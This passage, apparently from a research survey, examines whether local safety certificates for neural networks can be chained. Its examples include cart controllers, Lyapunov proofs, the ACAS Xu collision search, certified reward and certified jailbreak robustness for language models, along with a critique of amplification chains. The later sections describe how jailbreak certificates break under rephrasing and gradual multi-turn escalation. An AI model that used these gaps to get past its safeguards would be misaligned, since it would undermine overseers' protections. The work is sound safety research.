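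Given all this, a simple filter would make any network safe. Before each push reaches the motor, the filter would replace any value outside the table's limits with the nearest permitted one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a larger version of this arrangement, in which an action goes ahead only after a check. Certifying the network would show that the filter never has to change a value.

The chain also leaves the network's aim open. Consider two networks that compute

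u = −0.45x + 0.02 and u = −0.45x − 0.02.

Both networks stay within the limits everywhere on the track. At x = 0.5, for example, they output −0.205 and −0.245. In still air, the first brings the cart to rest at about 0.044 and the second at about −0.044, where the push is zero. An observer would say they aim at different places, but they have the same certificates and the same permanent guarantee. If a fragile sensor lies on the track between 0.04 and 0.05, the first network parks the cart on top of it, even though every step of the proof is correct.

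### Controllers with a proved resting point

Control engineers have traditionally understood safety as forward invariance, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) look for forward-invariant sets from the position of a regulator who receives a finished controller from a company and cannot retrain it. They treat the controller and the machine as one function from the present state to the next. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that every state in a box leads to a state in the same box, which would make the box forward-invariant.

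For the cart, the box from −1 to 1 works. More complicated machines rarely have a suitable box, because the states the system never leaves form a curved shape. Song and colleagues therefore train a second network to translate the state into new coordinates in which the curved shape becomes a box. For all 45 systems they tried, they found a set of states that the system provably never leaves, while a method adapted from earlier work found no such set for any of them. The regulator still has to list the forbidden states and check that the set contains none of them.

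A stronger kind of certificate also shows where the system ends up. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like height in a valley. V is zero at a chosen resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

V(x′) < V(x) for every x except the resting point.

A state that keeps moving downhill cannot climb out of the valley, and under mild conditions it approaches the bottom.

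Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a small network as the controller and another as V. To prove that V falls, they cut a region of states into cells and calculate an upper limit on V(x′) − V(x) for each cell. If every limit is below zero, V falls throughout the region. The method requires a known law of motion, and they tested it only on a pendulum that a motor has to hold upright and a vehicle following a circular path, each described by two state variables.

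The system may not be safe even where V falls, because a pendulum near the edge of that region can step outside it, where the proof does not apply. The guarantee therefore covers only states where V is low enough that the system cannot leave the region. For the best design, these states made up 23% of the region on average. The researchers then verified one ring after another around the region, without retraining, and enlarged the guaranteed area about sixfold.

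Lyapunov certificates come closest to proving a goal in the behavioural sense, because they show that a system reaches the same outcome from many starting points. But a marble in a bowl also has a Lyapunov function, and few people would say the marble has a goal. The certificate also doesn't cover what the controller would do under a different law of motion, which is where knowing its goal would be most useful.

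Even the resting point is certified only approximately. V hardly changes near the resting point, so it is hard to prove numerically that V falls there, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the point out of the proof. Suppose the proof for the cart uses V = x², with a resting point at 0, and leaves out positions within 0.05 of it. In still air, V falls everywhere else for both of the networks above. Both are therefore certified for a resting point at 0, although one settles at 0.044 and the other at −0.044.

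### Collision avoidance in flight

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show how much can go wrong when local certificates have not been chained together. Katz and colleagues proved several properties that bear directly on safety. In certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, none of the 42 networks they checked for this ever advises "clear of conflict". One network always advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also tested ordinary robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one network and certified all five at a radius of 0.025.

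Each of these properties concerns one answer from one network. In flight, the system switches between 45 networks, depending on its last advisory and on how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether aircraft that follow the advisories avoid each other. They added the equations of flight and assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.

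Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups and calculated which states one second earlier could have led to each group. They repeated this until no earlier states remained or they reached a valid starting position. To make the search finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks, so a network's answer is constant within each small cell. Every cell is therefore a certified region by construction, and together the cells cover the whole operating range.

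The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft still collided when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one case, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get away. A proof that the system commands a turn would be true here, but the aircraft would still collide. In another case, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path.

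A third encounter illustrates a problem with local certificates. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its range, so a small certified ball around one would not include the other. Bak and Tran consider the jump in the angle a likely cause of the collision.

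These results don't contradict the earlier proofs, which were not about collisions. Bak and Tran also completed a chain for a narrower case, proving that the version with rounding is safe when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

Random testing is a poor substitute for a safety guarantee because it can miss rare failures. In simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only about one per 21 million when the altitude difference was changing.

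One way to chain local certificates is to divide the work between a proof and a verifier. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a logical proof of which actions are safe in each state for unlimited time. A verifier then checks that the network never chooses any other action. The table for the cart works in the same way, since the limits on u come from the law of motion and the verifier only has to check the network against them. The method found unsafe advice when applied to networks that tell pilots to climb or descend. In one case, a network first advised climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then advised descending at that rate.

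### Certified reward

Another way to chain local certificates, used in reinforcement learning, is to add up the reward. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who can alter a network's observations by up to ε at every step but cannot alter the world itself. They use a form of randomized smoothing to certify the action at each step, then calculate how low the total reward could fall over a fixed number of steps.

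Suppose a game with no chance in it lasts three steps, and the certified radii of the three actions are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. If ε is below 0.1, the attacker cannot change any action, so the game and its reward stay the same. If ε is 0.2, the attacker may be able to change the second action. The method then follows both possible games from that point, certifies the actions in the new one, and takes the lower total reward. With a larger ε or a longer game, the number of possible games can grow very quickly.

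This extends certification from a network's individual answers to the outcomes of its actions. On the Atari game Freeway, attacks on some networks reduced the reward exactly to the guaranteed level, so no higher guarantee was possible for those networks. On Pong, the guarantee was above zero only against weak attacks.

A second method avoids the branching by adding noise to the network's observations throughout the game. It guarantees that the median reward under attack is at least the reward at a lower percentile of noisy games without an attack. That percentile is Φ(−ε√H/σ), where H is the number of steps and σ is the amount of noise. If ε is a tenth of σ, it is the 16th percentile after 100 steps and about the 2nd after 400. After 1,600 steps, it is about the 0.003rd, so the guaranteed reward is one that only about three games in 100,000 fall below.

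The researchers supply the reward function, so a high certified reward does not show that the network is pursuing that reward. In the coin game, a network that always runs to the right could earn a high certified reward on levels where the coin is at the right end.

### One message to a language model

In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, and how it changes depends partly on another person. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties of meaning, because they usually can't be expressed mathematically. Certificates for language models therefore measure changes to a text by the number of characters or tokens changed, where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

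*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) smooths a language model by running it on many copies of the user's message, each with k of its N tokens kept at random and the rest hidden. The system refuses or complies according to what the model does on the majority of copies. The developer's fixed instructions stay visible in every copy, and the certificate assumes that the attacker cannot change them.

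Suppose the model refuses in a share p of the copies, and an attacker then changes R tokens. Only copies that include a changed token can produce a different result. Their share is

q = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. The share of refusals can therefore fall by at most q, and refusal keeps its majority if p − q is above one half. Take a message of 40 tokens, with 10 kept in each copy and refusals in 95% of copies. If the attacker changes two tokens, q is 0.44 and the certificate holds. If the attacker changes three, q is 0.59 and the certificate fails.

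The condition printed in the paper is too weak. For a majority of refusals it reduces to p > q, which would certify nine changed tokens in this example. A three-token message gives a counterexample. Suppose each copy keeps one token and the model refuses two of the three copies. Then p is 2/3 and, for one changed token, q is 1/3, so the printed condition holds. But if changing the token in one of the refused copies makes the model comply, the majority flips. The stricter condition repairs the proof but gives much smaller radii.

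Attackers can easily go beyond a radius of two tokens by rephrasing the message or adding a paragraph. The certificate also covers only the choice between refusing and complying, so a model that refused everything would get the largest certificates. The method may still be a good defence in practice. Combined with extra training on messages with hidden tokens, it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%.

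### Fifty messages to a language model

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) extends certificates to whole conversations. It defines p as the lowest chance, over all safe states of the conversation and all permitted messages, that the conversation is still safe after one more turn. The chance that it stays safe for k turns is then at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.08 after 50.

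| Chance of safety per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | Almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.90 |

Liu and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this decay. They consider a system where every turn is safe with probability p, whatever happened before and whatever the attacker writes. Its chance of staying safe for k turns is exactly pᵏ, so any higher guarantee would be false. The cart's guarantee does not decay because each link holds with probability 1 as long as the wind stays within its limit, so the probability for the whole chain is also 1.

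A better bound needs an assumption about how conversations develop, and Liu and colleagues offer two. The first is that conversations fall into groups, called modes, and that staying within a mode is safer than moving to another. In their example, 17 turns within modes at 0.98 each and three moves between modes at 0.7 each give a bound of 0.24 over 20 turns, compared with 0.12 for 20 turns at 0.9 each. The 0.24 bound holds only if the attacker cannot change modes more than three times. Twenty changes at 0.7 each would reduce it to less than 0.001.

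The second assumption, safety persistence, is that with probability at least β the next state is safe and keeps at least a fixed share of its distance from the nearest unsafe state. This gives a bound of βᵏ. The paper presents this bound as an improvement when β is greater than p, but by its own definitions β is at most p, because every turn that counts toward β is safe and so also counts toward p. The new bound could help only if p were a loose estimate and β a better one. For one model, LLaMA-2, the estimates were 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p.

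Both bounds also still shrink exponentially. The assumptions can slow the decay but do not stop it.

The guarantee covers only small edits to a reference message, and the main experiments allowed five changed characters. Real attackers can write anything, and they often start with harmless requests and gradually make them more harmful. Liu and colleagues tried such attacks on six models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models stayed safe more often than the bound required. But the bound doesn't apply to these attacks, and it was so low that exceeding it is weak evidence. For GPT-4o, the bound was 55% after five turns and 32% after ten, while 78% and 62% of the attacked conversations stayed safe.

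The inputs to the bound are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues estimate them from 100 samples per mode, but the definitions refer to the worst state and the worst message, which a sample can easily miss. Even if all 100 samples were safe, at 95% confidence they would support a lower bound of only about 0.97 on the chance of a safe response in each turn, or 0.22 over 50 turns. A program classified responses as safe or unsafe by searching for typical refusal phrases and words on a list, so a harmful answer in unusual words could pass. Replacing the program with a neural classifier changed the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2 only from 0.36 to 0.33, but both detectors could miss the same kinds of harm.

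### From a trusted model to a faster one

Christiano proposed a chain that runs from one model to the next, rather than from one moment to the next like the chains above. The first step verifies a fast model against a slow, trusted model of an overseer. A person can then consult many copies of the fast model to judge harder cases than before, which Christiano calls amplification. The next step verifies a new fast model against a slow model of this larger team, and the process repeats.

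Each proof compares two networks, and verifiers already handle simple comparisons of this type. Katz and colleagues placed two copies of a network side by side to prove that a small change to any input never changes the output much, but they succeeded only for small networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 verification competition introduced a format in which one specification can refer to several networks.

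If each proof were exact, errors would not build up. In practice a proof would probably allow some slack, and the growth of the error would then depend on how each team combines its answers. Suppose that responses get a danger score between 0 and 1, and that each proof allows the fast model's score to differ from the slow model's by up to 0.01. If the next team adds up the scores of three parts of a problem, the possible error triples before the next proof adds another 0.01. It grows from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.13, 0.40 and 1.21, so by the fifth model it exceeds the full range of the score and the guarantee rules nothing out. If the team averages the scores instead, the possible error grows by only 0.01 each time. If the team's own checking cut the inherited error to 55% of its size, the total would never exceed about 0.022. The two cart networks work in this last way, since each step cuts the distance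 from the resting point to 55% before the wind adds to it.

The first link is harder because there is no earlier model to compare it with. Christiano would start with narrow questions or weak models, or leave people out and start from a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules. But a guarantee for narrow questions doesn't extend to broad ones, a weak model may fail to detect a subtle catastrophe, and nobody has written down rules that are both simple and good enough. Christiano considers the options plausible but doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

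These proofs can extend trust in the first model to later models, but they cannot establish that the first model is trustworthy. If the first model accepts a harmful response in some rare situation, a fast model can give that response and still pass. A model proven to agree closely with the first would also keep any bad goal the first had. Trust in the first model therefore has to rest on evidence from outside the chain, such as testing, human judgement or an understanding of its internal workings.

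### What a chain needs

Local certificates can be chained only if every state that one certificate allows the system to reach lies inside the region where the next certificate applies. The law of motion has to include everything the network's outputs can affect, and the description of what is unsafe has to use the same variables. The network's weights also have to stay fixed.

For a chain of unlimited length, each step must also restore whatever safety margin it uses up. The cart does this because the pushes bring it back towards the middle faster than the wind can move it away. No one has found a quantity for conversations that provably behaves this way. Liu and colleagues try to use the distance from the nearest unsafe state, but they allow it to shrink at every turn and measure it between numerical summaries of the text, which may not track danger at all.

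A text game would be a fair test of whether certificates can be chained for language models. Researchers could write a game with a few thousand states, complete rules and a list of forbidden states. A small language model would play one character, and an attacker would play another, using messages from a fixed grammar. The researchers would then look for a set of safe states that no permitted message can make the model leave. If they could prove that such a set exists, the guarantee would hold for any number of turns, and a separate team of attackers should never break it.

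Researchers could then gradually enlarge the grammar towards ordinary English and record where the proofs fail. Chains could guarantee safe conduct in any world whose rules someone can write down if the proofs still worked for nearly free text. If the proofs failed after a few hundred possible messages, chains would remain a method for machines with known physics and only a few state variables.
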